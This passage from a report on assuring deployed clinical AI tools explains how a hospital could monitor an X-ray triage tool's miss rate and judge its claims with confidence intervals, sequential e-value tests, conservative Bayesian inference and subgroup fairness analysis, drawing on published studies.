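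The study's two main measures were AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with what happened. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before release, in months 0–5, and later | Calibration slope before release, in months 0–5, and later |
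|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcomes predicted from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates had already become less accurate. A hospital that monitored only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed the problem late. This loss of accuracy matters when staff act on a fixed risk threshold, because it can change how many patients exceed it.

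Kopanitsa also found that calibration tended to be worse when more of a system's inputs were missing when it made a prediction, for instance because laboratory results had not come back. For the deterioration system, the standardised association with missing inputs was −0.42, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. These associations don't establish that missing inputs caused the decline in calibration.

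It is unclear how closely the study reproduces real deployments. Kopanitsa describes routine data from working systems, but also calls the paper a "conceptual and methodological contribution", and a table comparing it with earlier evaluations lists its monitoring signals as "explicitly modeled". Outsiders can't easily check, because the systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted. The figures make it plausible that a case can lapse even if nobody changes the model, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often or how fast that happens. Kopanitsa also warns against treating the rates as universal.

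The wider evidence is limited. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records and found 18 relevant empirical studies, only a few of which monitored systems in live use. The results are mixed. One model performed much worse when researchers first ran it on new patients without showing clinicians its output, while another performed consistently even as the clinical context changed. Degradation is therefore a risk, but hospitals shouldn't assume every system will degrade.

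Three of these researchers and four others also reviewed 25 earlier reviews in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). They found that the literature consistently recommends monitoring, but that thresholds and corrective responses are weakly standardised. They caution that some of the agreement may come from reviews citing the same sources. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap in 44 studies of AI in production, where tools rarely connect live signals to accountable people and compliance evidence. This fits Alsayed's complaint that monitoring often leads to no action. However, the evidence comes from published research, and an organisation with good procedures may never write a paper about them.

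### What monitoring can miss

Most tools are harder to check than the hospital's, whose misses are discovered within a day. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed diagnoses for the outpatient system took two to eight weeks to arrive. With quarterly reviews, a fault that began on the first day of a quarter could take 21 weeks to appear in a complete set of figures, because the quarter lasts 13 weeks and the last diagnoses could take another eight.

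Some outcomes never become known. A police force that uses facial recognition to find wanted people in a crowd usually doesn't learn which ones the system missed. The hospital would have a similar problem if it stopped reading unflagged scans. It could read a random sample of them instead, but misses are rare. If the tool left 3,000 scans unflagged in a quarter and 24 of them were urgent, a 10% sample would include only two or three of the urgent scans on average.

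Kopanitsa proposes using immediately available signals, such as missing or delayed inputs, as an early warning, then confirming any problem when the outcomes arrive. This is sensible, but the early signals can't show whether the tool misses more than 10% of urgent scans.

Changes in the inputs, known as input drift, are an imperfect guide too. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review of 18 studies found clinically meaningful drift without an obvious drop in overall performance. If the hospital bought a scanner that produced slightly brighter images, a drift alarm might go off even though the tool still worked well. The alarm alone would not refute Claim 1.1, but staff should still investigate, because the new scanner is outside the operating conditions and a good overall figure can hide worse performance in a subgroup.

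Harm can also occur without input drift. Suppose the radiologists adopt a guideline that counts a small collapsed lung as urgent. The X-rays look the same and the tool gives them the same scores, but it now misses more of the urgent scans. Monitoring only the images would not detect this, so the hospital should also treat a change in its definition of "urgent" as a trigger. People's reactions to the tool can cause harm as well. Another study in the same review documented a probable case of automation bias, in which a person relies too much on a machine's output.

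A tool's alerts can change the outcomes that staff use to judge it. In a hypothetical ward, 80 patients would need intensive care without early treatment. An early-warning tool flags 60 of them and misses 20, a miss rate of 25%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, and 30 of them never need intensive care. The records then show 50 transfers to intensive care, 20 of them unflagged, so the miss rate appears to be 40%. The ward might restrict the tool because of this higher rate, even though the tool detects patients as well as before and its alerts helped 30 of them avoid intensive care.

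If the tool were retrained on these records, the 30 patients whom treatment protected would look like false alarms, and the new model might learn not to flag similar patients. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could prevent harmful retraining.

This problem affects the X-ray tool less, because early treatment doesn't change what was on the original scan. But the tool's flags may influence the radiologist who decides whether the scan was urgent. This would make the tool look better than it is, because a miss that the radiologist also overlooks isn't counted. The hospital could detect such misses only through the second readings, and only if the second radiologist can't see the flags.

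## Judging a claim when the data are limited

The claim is that the tool misses at most 10% of urgent scans. In the first quarter, it missed 24 of the hospital's 400, or 6%. That is below 10%, but the claim is about the tool's underlying miss rate, which nobody observes directly. With the same tool, scanners and kinds of patient, the count could easily have been 19 or 31, depending on who happened to come in.

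### Supported, contradicted or undetermined

A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, includes a rate p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of scans.

For a rate of 10% and 400 scans, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so 1.96 standard errors is 2.9 points. The observed 6% is 4 points from 10%, so 10% is outside the interval. Repeating the check for other rates gives a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 8.8%. The "95%" means that intervals calculated this way include the true rate in about 95% of samples.

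The claim is supported if the whole interval is within the bound, contradicted if the whole interval is beyond it, and undetermined if the interval crosses it. On these figures, Claim 1.1 is supported. For women under 40, the interval around 6 of 40 runs from 7% to 29%, so Claim 1.2 is undetermined.

With a 10% bound, the verdicts depend on the count like this:

| Urgent scans | Supported | Undetermined | Contradicted |
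|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (about two weeks) | 0–1 missed | 2–10 missed | 11 or more missed |
| 400 (one quarter) | 0–28 missed | 29–51 missed | 52 or more missed |
| 1,600 (one year) | 0–136 missed | 137–183 missed | 184 or more missed |

If the tool had missed 35 of 400, its observed rate would have been 8.75%, under 10%, but the claim would have been undetermined. The hospital should therefore decide before release whether its criterion applies to the observed rate or to the whole interval.

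Suppose the tool missed 5 of 60 urgent scans in its first two weeks. The vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant breach of the 10% bound", because the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 3.6% to 18.1%. But a tool with a true miss rate of 15% would miss five or fewer of 60 scans about one time in ten, so the lack of a significant breach doesn't show that the tool is acceptable. Collecting very little data is also the easiest way for a vendor to avoid finding a significant breach.

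The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which patients came in. It is valid only if the radiologists found every urgent scan the tool missed. If they had overlooked five more, the count would be 29 of 405 and the claim would go from supported to undetermined. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a method in which the case does not support its top claim until the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. By that rule, the hospital should obtain some second readings before it calls Claim 1.1 supported.

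### Checking again and again

The hospital will probably check the figures every week rather than wait for the end of the quarter. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for repeated checks, and each one is another opportunity for a chance run of bad results to push the interval past the bound.

In the 1970s, statisticians worked out how much repeated testing raises the risk of a false positive in clinical trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would find a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments if they tested the accumulating data at the 5% level. The chance is 5% with one test, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. Klim McPherson had already published a figure of nearly 20% for ten tests, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article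 on sequential analysis*.

At the hospital, a tool whose true miss rate was exactly at the bound would have about a 19% chance of being judged clearly above or below it at least once in ten weekly checks. False reassurance is as much of a risk as a false alarm, because a manager who checks every week and stops at the first interval that falls below the bound will probably get one eventually.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. Pocock found that researchers who plan ten looks at the data should require significance at about the 1% level each time, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. He applied a similar correction to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the corrected level of 1.58%,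 and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

This correction requires fixing the number of looks at the data in advance, which a hospital can't do if it plans to use its tool indefinitely. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring when outcomes arrive late, explains that traditional confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. Confidence sequences and e-values remain valid no matter how often the hospital looks at the data.

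An e-value works like a running bet against the claim. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the idea to deployed models. The hospital would start with 1 unit of imaginary money and bet that the tool misses more than 10% of urgent scans. After t scans it would have

M = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − 0.10)] × [1 + λ₂(z₂ − 0.10)] × … × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − 0.10)]

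Here z is 1 for a missed scan and 0 for a scan the tool flagged correctly. The stake λ can change from scan to scan, but it must be at least 0 and below 10, and the hospital must choose it before knowing the result. If the true miss rate is 10% or less, each factor averages no more than 1, so M is not expected to grow, however the hospital chooses the stakes. The chance that M ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the hospital raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

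With a constant stake of 2, each miss multiplies M by 2.8 and each correct flag multiplies it by 0.8. If the tool missed 3 of the first 10 urgent scans, M would be 2.8³ × 0.8⁷, or about 4.6, which is some evidence against the claim but not enough to contradict it. If the tool also missed 3 of the next 10, M would be about 21, enough to contradict the claim after only 20 scans.

An M below 20 doesn't support the claim, for the same reason as before. To show compliance, the hospital has to bet the other way, using factors of 1 + λ(0.10 − z). A stake of 0.5 multiplies the total by 1.05 for a correct flag and by 0.55 for a miss. The first quarter's 24 misses in 400 would bring the total to about 54, well above 20, so Claim 1.1 would be supported even if someone had checked the results every day. For 5 misses in 60, the total is 0.74 and the bet against the claim also stays well below 20, so the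 verdict is undetermined.

Timans and colleagues offer this reverse test only for data that do not shift over time. A good total applies to the tool and the patients as they were when the data were collected, and does not guarantee that the tool will still perform acceptably in the month after the hospital replaces a scanner.

A confidence sequence turns the same idea into an interval by running the test against every possible miss rate and keeping those it hasn't rejected. Because the interval must stay valid whenever the hospital looks at the data, it is wider than one designed for a single look. One simple version, which spreads its bets evenly over all possible rates, gives about 2.6% to 11.2% for 24 misses in 400. That would leave the claim undetermined, although the reverse test supports it. Both methods are valid but can disagree, so the hospital has to choose its method and stakes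 before the data arrive, as it did with its bound.

A bet that has run for a long time can also be slow to detect a rise in the miss rate. A constant stake of 2 would lose nearly everything during a good quarter. If the miss rate then jumped to 20%, M would take more than 2,000 urgent scans, or well over a year, to recover and reach 20. A bet started afresh would typically take about 110 scans. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by staking nothing while the running miss rate is below the bound, and by using only recent data. They warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

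They tested the method on a classifier of satellite images, trained on 11 years of images and monitored on the next five. A plain running average rejected some settings too early. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, the betting method detected soonest that errors had passed the limit, though all of these methods were slower than the plain average.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) shows why it matters which claim a test is about. Xu monitored two models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using data on 1.3 million loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model can get the number of early repayments wrong and still be good at predicting who will repay early. Xu therefore tested the number and the who separately, with an alarm at 20 for each. One model was retrained every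 January, and the other stayed as it was in 2015.

In tests starting from January 2016, the evidence that the overall level was wrong passed 20 in January 2018 for both models. The evidence that the calibration slope had fallen below its permitted minimum had not reached 20 for either model by August 2025. A third test, which looks for any change in the slope, flagged a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. The two slope results are consistent because a slope can fall and still be above the minimum. Similarly, the hospital's miss rate could rise from 4% to 7% without breaching Claim 1.1.

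Xu also found that about 70% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUROC over this period would have occurred with a constant slope, because of chance and the changing mix and number of loans. A team that investigated every dip would waste a lot of time. The change test can also raise false alarms. Because it restarts every month, it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months, not that one will probably never happen.

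*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends sequential tests to models that keep updating themselves after release, and adds a version that does not require the true outcomes.

### Harms too rare to count

Misses are common enough to count. Other harms, such as the tool attaching its result to the wrong patient's record, should almost never happen. Suppose the hospital takes 16,000 chest X-rays in the first year and finds no such mix-up. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

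If the true chance of a mix-up is p, the chance of seeing none in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound very close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 16,000 scans the bound is about 1 in 5,300. The hospital could reasonably claim a rate below 1 in 5,000, but not below 1 in 10,000.

Supporting a claim of one mix-up per million scans would take 3 million scans without a mix-up, or nearly 190 years at this hospital. A single mix-up would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million scans. Pooling the records of 190 hospitals would reduce the wait to a year, but only if the tool works the same way in all of them despite their different scanners and record systems. In practice, a single hospital can't support a one-in-a-million claim just by monitoring its own scans.

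The claim has to draw on other evidence, such as a check in the software that compares patient numbers before saving a result. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines such evidence with a clean operating record. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a full prior distribution, meaning how likely the assessor considers every possible failure rate before seeing the data. Few people can honestly supply one. CBI requires only a partial statement of those beliefs and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

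Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, from reviewing the design, that a mix-up is impossible. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the failure rate is only just above the claimed bound, b, because that is where a bad system would be hardest to tell from a good one. After n scans without a mix-up, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − b)ⁿ]

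A clean year of 16,000 scans raises the assessor's confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 from 90% to 97.8%, but raises confidence in a claim of one in a million only from 90% to 90.1%. Nearly all the confidence in the stronger claim therefore comes from the design review, and it would be a mistake to present the 90.1% as a finding from monitoring.

Researchers have mostly applied CBI to driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. It also argues that limited prior knowledge can still yield useful conservative claims. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further work that identifies cases where road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired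 reliability. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal to release a vehicle in stages, so that little is at risk while the evidence is thin and each failure-free stage supports the next.

CBI can also help when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports that assessors often reuse all their old evidence after a change or throw all of it away, and proposes counting it at a reduced weight instead. If the hospital opened a second site with a different scanner, it might count 16,000 clean scans from the first site as 8,000, though someone would still have to justify the choice of one half.

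The most obvious objection to CBI is that "90% sure" is somebody's opinion. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor didn't specify, but it takes the assessor's stated beliefs as given. If the design review was overconfident, the result will be too, especially for very rare harms, where the operating record is too short to correct the error.

A second criticism, from Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) in *CUBICS*, is that many Bayesian arguments from field data assume a single failure rate for all conditions and treat every trial as independent. The 2022 paper on independence addresses part of this, because its version of CBI allows test results to depend on one another. But a vision system may perform worse in fog, and a long record of sunny days gives little evidence of how it performs there.

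Herd and colleagues give the example of an object detector tested on 24,650 people in driving images. It found 65% of them overall, a figure that looks very certain because the sample is so large. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. They treat this as a sign that engineers should restrict use in fog or collect more data. The result looks worse than that, because a Wilson interval for 5 of 22 runs from 10% to 43%, far below 65%. However, someone who searches through many combinations of weather and light should expect a few bad results by chance.

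### Putting a number on confidence

The three verdicts are deliberately coarse. Some researchers would rather attach a number to each claim and update it as data come in. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues do this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three parts add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones, the formulas are:

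- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data at all, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as observations accumulate, whether they are good or bad.

The researchers' example is a car's detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not have been good enough to justify such a low value.

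During simulated operation, software checks the detector in windows of ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If a window has one violation, the nine good frames give a belief of 9/12 (0.75), the one bad frame gives a disbelief of 1/12 (0.083), and the remaining 2/12 (0.167) is uncertainty.

Engineers next combine the window with the earlier opinion. If they simply added the counts, which is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule in this setting, they would have 2,343 good observations and 107 bad ones. Belief would fall from 0.9558 to 0.9555, a drop too small to notice. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add the evidence in this way but then apply a penalty, which moves part of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation and leaves uncertainty unchanged. A window with no evidence of a violation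 brings no penalty, so belief recovers slowly.

The researchers deliberately depart from Bayes' rule because a violation may call for prompt action, while a window without one is only weak evidence that all is well. This is sensible for an alarm, but the result is no longer a probability in the ordinary sense, because a violation counts once as data and again as a penalty. The method also assumes that separate windows are independent, which is doubtful when the same badly placed cone stays in view for several seconds. The researchers leave that problem for future work.

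A bigger problem is that the formulas measure how often the tool succeeds and don't include the claim's 10% bound on the miss rate. The hospital's 376 correct flags and 24 misses would give a belief of 0.935. If the tool had missed 60 of 400, or 15%, the belief would be 0.846, which still sounds like fairly strong support for a claim that the data contradict. A standard Bayesian calculation, which treats every miss rate as equally likely beforehand, puts the probability that the miss rate is at most 10% at about 99.7% for 24 misses and below 0.1% for 60. If the hospital wanted a number for its confidence in Claim 1.1, this probability would be much better than the belief score.

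Combining such numbers across a whole assurance case is harder still. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for doing so in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Two of the techniques used the same division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The proposers had mostly offered a worked example with a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples to see if the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques.

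In one example, a safety argument covers 21 hazards. Replacing good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it was still present lowered the calculated support for the whole argument only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still accepted the argument. Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, then lowered the support to 0.08. An analyst could therefore get almost any answer by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

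Another technique gave about 89% confidence that a system was safe when analysts were 85% confident that they had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that 85% to 0.1%, the result was still 86%. Few of the proposals included guidance on how to use the final number. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether 80% confidence is enough.

These tests do not refute the method of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, which came a decade later. Its immediate penalty makes bad news harder to hide, but a long run of windows without violations can still hide one. A demonstration in a simulator is also roughly the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient. They wanted to see whether different analysts would get similar answers and whether systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

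Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a more limited role for numbers. In their approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters. They estimate probabilities only after that, and a high probability can't make up for failing the first check. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that words can mislead too, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

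Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method added up the doubts. If a claim depends on three subclaims and assessors are 95% confident in each, the total doubt is at most 15%, so confidence in the claim is at least 85%. This bound is safe, but with 21 such subclaims it falls to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the method for general use. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the subclaims are related, for example whether they cover separate situations or back each other up. They show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

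That is an improvement, but a method can avoid known mistakes and still give inaccurate answers, and a better formula can't replace the missing studies of analysts and accidents. For now, it seems reasonable to use numbers for claims about things the hospital can count, such as misses, and to be wary of any single score for the whole case. Staff who saw only a score of 85% for Claim 1 wouldn't know that Claim 1.2 is undetermined, which is the fact they need most.

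### Which mistake would be worse?

None of this settles how much evidence is enough. The usual 95% is a convention with no special connection to X-rays. The hospital might mistakenly keep using a tool that misses too many urgent scans, which delays care for the patients whose scans it missed. It might also mistakenly restrict a tool that was fine, which delays care because urgent scans go back to the ordinary queue. Timans and colleagues give similar examples of costly false alarms, such as stopping a production line.

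The hospital should keep the tool if the probability that the claim is true exceeds K/(K + R), where K is the harm from wrongly keeping the tool and R is the harm from wrongly restricting it. This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and 90% when wrongly keeping the tool is nine times as bad.

In the first two weeks, there were 5 misses in 60. The same Bayesian calculation as before gives a probability of about 58% that the true miss rate is at most 10%. That is high enough to keep using the tool if wrongly keeping it and wrongly withdrawing it are equally bad, but far too low if wrongly keeping it is nine times worse. By the end of the quarter the probability is 99.7%, which is high enough unless the hospital considers wrongly keeping the tool more than 300 times as bad as wrongly withdrawing it.

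How to treat an undetermined claim therefore depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Where wrongly keeping a system in use would do serious harm, those who want to run it should bear the burden of proof, and it should run only while its claims are supported. Where the harm is small and easy to reverse, the system can reasonably run until a claim is contradicted. Safety engineers already do something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the software standard for commercial aircraft, which has five levels of assurance from A to E. They see numerical confidence as most useful for deciding how far to relax the evidence requirements for items that pose less risk.

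The burden can also shift while the data stay the same. If a radiologist reads every scan within the day, the hospital might accept 58% for a few weeks while it gathers more scans. If the department stopped reading unflagged scans, the same 5 in 60 would no longer be good enough. The people who estimate the harm from each choice should include some who would suffer it, because a manager who has just paid for the tool will more easily imagine the harm from switching it off than the harm from leaving it on.

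## Judging subgroups with few cases

In the first quarter, the X-ray tool missed 15% of urgent scans from women under 40 (6 of 40) and 5% from everyone else. These women accounted for a tenth of the urgent scans, so they barely affected the overall miss rate of 6%. Claim 1.2 covers them separately, but it is still undetermined because the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from about 7% to 29%.

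By the same method, 40 scans support the claim only if the tool misses none of them, and contradict it only if the tool misses 8 or more. If the true miss rate for this group were 20%, twice the bound, the tool would still miss fewer than 8 in about 44% of quarters. If the observed rate stayed at 15%, the hospital would need about 140 urgent scans to contradict the claim, which would take most of a year to collect.

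Only the urgent scans count towards this total. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the effective sample size for measuring a gap in detection rates is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. If the hospital X-rays 400 women under 40 in a quarter and only 40 of the scans are urgent, it can learn about misses from only those 40.

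Very large studies have the same difficulty. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals. The first test set had about 34,000 operations, but only about 2,600 were on women. The pneumonia model detected a smaller share of cases among women than among men, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1 to 34 percentage points.

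In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on past scans from 115,973 women in Britain. The mixed-ethnicity subgroup had 1,132 women but only 21 cancers. They estimate that measuring the difference between the AI and a human reader to within 5 points requires 150–200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup. They say this would take 10,000–15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their data it would take about 20,000–26,000.

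### False alarms across many groups

A hospital that checks many subgroups can also raise a false alarm about an acceptable tool. Suppose it names 20 separate groups, the tool's true miss rate is exactly 10% in each, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The hospital would probably investigate, and perhaps restrict, a tool that meets its bound in every group.

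The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group's test uses a 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the tool would now have to miss 11 of 40 scans, rather than 8, to contradict the claim. This puts a group's patients at greater risk because a high miss rate is harder to detect. If the tool's true miss rate for the group were 20%, the test would detect this in only about 16% of quarters, compared with 56% without the correction.

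Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It ranks the groups by p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the group's true rate just met the bound. With 20 groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on. It then finds the last group whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that group and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of alarms that are false to at most 5%.

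The hospital could instead treat an uncorrected alarm as a reason to test again. If one of the 20 groups triggers an alarm, staff can test that group alone on the next quarter's scans, without correcting for the other 19. This takes another quarter, but it seems the best choice when an easy precaution can protect the group in the meantime.

Whichever correction is used, the absence of an alarm does not count as a pass. With the Bonferroni correction, even a quarter with no misses in 40 cases would leave the claim undetermined.

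### Which groups to check

Naming the groups before release limits the number of tests and stops anyone from picking the groups that make the tool look good or bad. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) recommends also setting in advance a minimum sample size for each group and the response to a large gap. But this approach doesn't protect groups that nobody named.

Analysts often exclude very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes. Merging can hide a problem. If the hospital combined women under 40 with another group in which the tool missed none of 40 cases, the combined miss rate would be 6 of 80, or 7.5%, which looks acceptable. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race because other groups were too small.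 Their data included 19,688 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients after 2013, but that is only about 500 operations and perhaps five deaths a quarter.

Software can search for groups that nobody thought to name. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) suggests decision trees, which repeatedly split the cases by whatever feature best separates good results from bad. At the hospital, a search might find that the tool missed 4 of 9 urgent scans from men over 80 at weekends. The search picked that group because its figure was bad, so the figure probably exaggerates the problem, and only new scans can test whether the problem is real. The cause may also be unclear. If everyone wearing glasses in a set of photographs is also poorly lit, and nobody else is, an analyst can't tell which of the two causes a face-recognition system's errors.

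### Borrowing from other groups

Partial pooling uses results from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. It pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the group has little data. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the standard formula for the weight on the group's own rate:

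w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the chance variance in the group's observed rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. For 6 of 40, d is 0.15 × 0.85 / 40, or about 0.0032. If the true rates typically differ from the overall rate by 3 percentage points, σ² is 0.0009 and the weight is 0.22. The pooled estimate for women under 40 is then 0.22 × 15% + 0.78 × 6%, or about 8%.

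That result isn't enough for a pass. If the true rates typically differ by 6 points, the weight rises to 0.53 and the estimate to 10.8%. The 95% intervals, roughly 3–13% under the first assumption and 3–19% under the second, both include 10%, so the claim is still undetermined. The hospital would also have to estimate σ from a few groups, most of them small. Pooling assumes that women under 40 resemble other patients, which is what is in doubt. If the tool does fail them, pooling will make the failure look smaller.

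Kawano and colleagues tested the approach by estimating a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers per type. The full method reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Pooling alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from extra information, such as how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. In a second test, on users' ratings of chatbot replies, intervals for the groups with the least precise data shrank from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. For the hospital, the extra information might be a score for how hard each scan is to read.

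*SureMap* (Khodak, 2024) improves subgroup estimates by using data from the system's developer or its other customers. This works best if the system behaves similarly at each site.

Gathering more cases requires fewer assumptions, but it takes time. Kelly and colleagues suggest rolling windows, and a window of four quarters would give the hospital about 160 urgent scans from women under 40. But those scans might come from two versions of the tool. Four similar hospitals could together collect as many in one quarter.

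The extra cases must also be representative. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to be included. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A hospital that checked only scans that had led to complaints would have the same problem, however many complaints it received.

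### Why a subgroup's rate changes

A subgroup's miss rate can change because the tool has become better or worse for the same kinds of patient, because different patients now make up the group, or by chance.

Chance alone can produce large swings in the observed miss rate. If the true rate stayed at 10%, the tool would miss between 1 and 7 of 40 scans in about 94% of quarters, so the observed rate could move between 2.5% and 17.5% without any change in performance. A real change is more likely if the rate stays high for several quarters, or if it rose just after an update.

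A change in who is in the group can be harder to notice. Suppose the tool misses 5% of young women's urgent scans on the hospital's older scanner and 25% on the newer one. When a tenth of the scans come from the newer scanner, the group's miss rate is 7%. If a clinic then moves and half the scans come from the newer scanner, the rate rises to 15%, although the tool performs as before on each scanner. With 20 scans from each, the hospital would expect 1 miss on the older scanner and 5 on the newer, or 6 misses in 40 scans.

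Staff can check for this by comparing the rates within each scanner, though 20 scans each will rarely be enough to tell. If a change in the mix is the cause, these women's scans still go unflagged too often, but the hospital should investigate the scanner rather than retrain the tool on more young women.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when a disease becomes more common, some fairness measures change and others don't, even if the tool handles each kind of scan as well as before. Suppose the tool flags 90% of a group's urgent scans and 5% of the rest. If the proportion of urgent scans rises from 10% to 20%, the tool will flag 22% of the group's scans instead of 13.5%, but its miss rate will still be 10%. A hospital that required equal flagging rates for all groups would see a breach even though nothing had gone wrong with the tool.

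An alarm on the overall figures can also come from a change in the mix of patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated a growing share of patients from two groups in which a model performed poorly, one of them women aged 80 and over. A CUSUM chart, which adds up shortfalls over time, quickly detected the lasting fall in overall sensitivity. The alarm was correct, but it could not show that the model had not become worse for any group. Alarm levels may also transfer poorly between sets of patients. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, a level tuned on one set failed on others.

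### Fairness drift in clinical models

Researchers call it fairness drift when performance changes differently for different groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asked whether and when such drift should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Davis and colleagues have since published the largest of the studies described here, covering 1,739,666 operations over 11 years. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked performance gaps by race and sex every quarter until 2023, with and without updates meant to keep the models accurate for patients overall.

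In the original models, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updating the models brought the gap back to near its starting size for readmission, partly corrected it for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

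The gap between two groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the two groups became more equal. Updating the model helped men more and left a larger gap than the original model had in later years. Measured by accuracy instead, the gap between the sexes had been widening over the same period, so the verdict would have depended on the choice of fairness measure. The hospital's criterion avoids part of this problem because it sets a bound for each group as well as for the total, and a group's result can't improve just because another group's gets worse.

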